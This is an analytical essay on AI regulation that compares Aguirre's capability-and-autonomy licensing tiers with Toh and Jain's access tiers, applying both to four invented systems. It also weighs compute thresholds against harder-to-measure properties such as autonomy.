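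Under the licences, a developer would have to register a system strong in two of the three properties before training it, and pass independent audits before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training, and the finished system would need an off switch that nobody could remove. Even Aguirre's scheme relies on computing power for its strictest rule, which would ban any model that took more than 10^27 operations to train, or that ran at more than 10^20 operations a second, until countries agreed to lift the limit.

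The safe harbours leave a gap for misuse. A virology tool could qualify for one because it is narrow and another because it is passive, and Aguirre doesn't mention an exception in his liability rules like the one he suggests for his tiers.

### Deciding who gets access

Toh and Jain propose sorting models into tiers that determine who can use them. Anyone could download the models in Tier 1, which are for learning. Users of the more capable models in Tier 2 might have to register and prove their identity. Only approved organisations could use Tier 3, and the operator would log their activity and could cut off their access.

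Regulators would give a system four provisional tiers, one each for its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest becomes its tier. A model whose capability puts it in Tier 2 can move up to Tier 3 if it works for long periods with authority to act, or if it can acquire resources or change its own deployment. The comparison below applies both sets of rules to four invented systems.

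| System | Aguirre's licences | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, narrow agent that books meeting rooms unsupervised | Second-lowest of five tiers | Tier 3, for autonomous operation |
| Narrow, passive virology expert | Second-lowest by the count, but he would raise it | Tier 2 or 3, because of its field |
| Passive chatbot with the best capabilities available | Middle tier | Tier 3, for capability |
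| General agent with the best capabilities available | Second-highest tier | Tier 3 |

Taking the highest score handles the virology tool much better than counting properties does. But it also puts the booking agent in the same tier as the most capable general agent, because Toh and Jain place any system offered for autonomous operation in at least Tier 3. Organisations would then have to be vetted before they could use the agent to book a room, which few people would want.

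Toh and Jain's rule also doesn't fit their own reason for worrying about autonomy, that it "multiplies the consequence" of a mistake or misuse. Because the rule takes the maximum score, a system already in Tier 3 for its capability stays there however much freedom it gains. Multiplying the scores would separate the chatbot from the agent, but nobody knows how to assign the scores this would need. They also acknowledge that restricting the best models concentrates power in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

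### Are these properties too hard to measure?

The main practical argument for thresholds based on computing power is that a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the company's chips. Nobody can measure a model's autonomy before it is trained. Even afterwards, a developer and a regulator could disagree over whether a system was narrow, or whether a person who approved 500 actions an hour was really overseeing them.

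Some parts of a system's design are easier to check than others. An inspector can find out whether an agent has internet access, can spend money or can edit its own scaffold. It is harder to establish whether someone could easily turn a chatbot into an agent, but a team of engineers could spend a week trying. Courts also apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day. The difficulty is likely to lead to mistakes and lawsuits, but it doesn't justify ignoring these properties altogether.

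Computing power is easier to measure partly because it is less directly related to risk. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large general-purpose models improved at that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^27 operations today with 10^26 in about two and a half years. The new model might qualify for his safe harbour for small models, even if it was strong in all three properties. To prevent this, the threshold would have to keep falling, and it would eventually start to cover ordinary computers.

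It also misses small specialist models such as AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

Toh and Jain suggest using computing power to set a minimum tier, which other evidence can raise. This would save a lot of work. The Code of Practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests of a model. At that pace, one team would need about 83 years to test 1,000 models for a single risk, but two and a half years to test the 30 that used the most computing power. The team would then have time to examine how much those 30 could do without supervision, but it would need another way to find a dangerous biological tool among the other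 970.
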